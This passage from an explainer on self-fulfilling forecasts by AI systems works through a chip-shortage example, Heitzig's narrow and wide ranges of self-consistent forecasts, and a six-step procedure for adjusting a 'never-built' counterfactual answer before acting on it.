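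The lower end of the range describes what happens if the system refuses to answer. A refusal leaves the developer's chip orders in place, but those orders would not exist if the system had never been built, so the 14% figure for the never-built world falls outside the range.

Someone also has to choose between a narrower and a wider version of Heitzig's method. In his startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. He supposes that with no forecast the startup has a 40% chance of success, which is below the tipping point at 80%. The narrower version then gives a range of 10% to about 26%, plus a few isolated values up to 40%, so the founder would not learn that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. The wider version includes every self-consistent forecast and gives a range of 10% to 90%. For the panic version of the shortage, the narrower answer is just 20% and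 the wider one is 20% to 95%. A cautious buyer would probably want the wider answer, even though it is too vague for most decisions.

### A procedure for using the answer

These steps assume that somebody already has a never-built answer and wants to act on it.

1. Write down the decision and the figure at which it would change. For the company, that is a 25% chance of a shortage.

2. Check whether the question is about the system's absence. If so, use the answer as it stands. An official who wants to know how much the developer's chip orders added to the risk can compare 14% with 20%. Results that readers can check for themselves, such as a proof, are also usable as they are.

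3. If the question is about the real future, estimate the largest effect that the system could plausibly have. If even that would not change the decision, the answer is still good enough. A company that stockpiles only above 60% can rely on the 14%, because in the original example repeated reactions take the real chance no higher than 40%.

4. If the effect could change the decision, add it in two parts. The developer's orders raise the 14% to 20%, and buyers' reaction to a published 14% adds another seven points, for a total of 27%. The second part depends on how strongly buyers react, which is 0.5 in the formula. If nobody knows that number, it helps to find the value at which the decision changes. Here it is about 0.36, so the company should stockpile if it expects a stronger reaction than that.

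5. Before adding anything, check whether the answer already includes a substitute system. With a likely substitute whose forecasts move the market all year, the never-built answer was 36.5%. Adding six points for the developer's orders and 18 for buyers' reaction would give 61%. But publishing 36.5% in the real market leads to a chance of only 38%, because the substitute's forecasts had already caused most of the same stockpiling in the imagined world.

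6. Keep the corrected figure among a few readers. If the whole market will see it, the correction needs correcting too, and a self-consistent forecast or a range is a better choice.

In other cases it is better to ask a different question from the start:

| Situation | What to ask about |
|---|---|
| The fact is settled, or the answer can't affect the event | The real world |
| The event is near and depends on current conditions, but readers might affect it | The hidden-answer world |
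| The reader is choosing between actions | The outcome of each action |
| Many people will read the forecast and act on it | The effect of each possible answer, or a range |
| Rival forecasts could lock in a disaster | The no-AI world, despite its greater drift |

Anyone who passes on a baseline answer should include the premise with the number, because a buyer who reads only "14%" will take it for an ordinary forecast. A buyer who reads "14% if nobody had built this system and no rival had replaced it" may raise the figure to account for the real market, or ignore it. Either response could change the 0.5 in the formula, so an estimate of buyers' reactions based on earlier forecasts, stated without the premise, may not apply.
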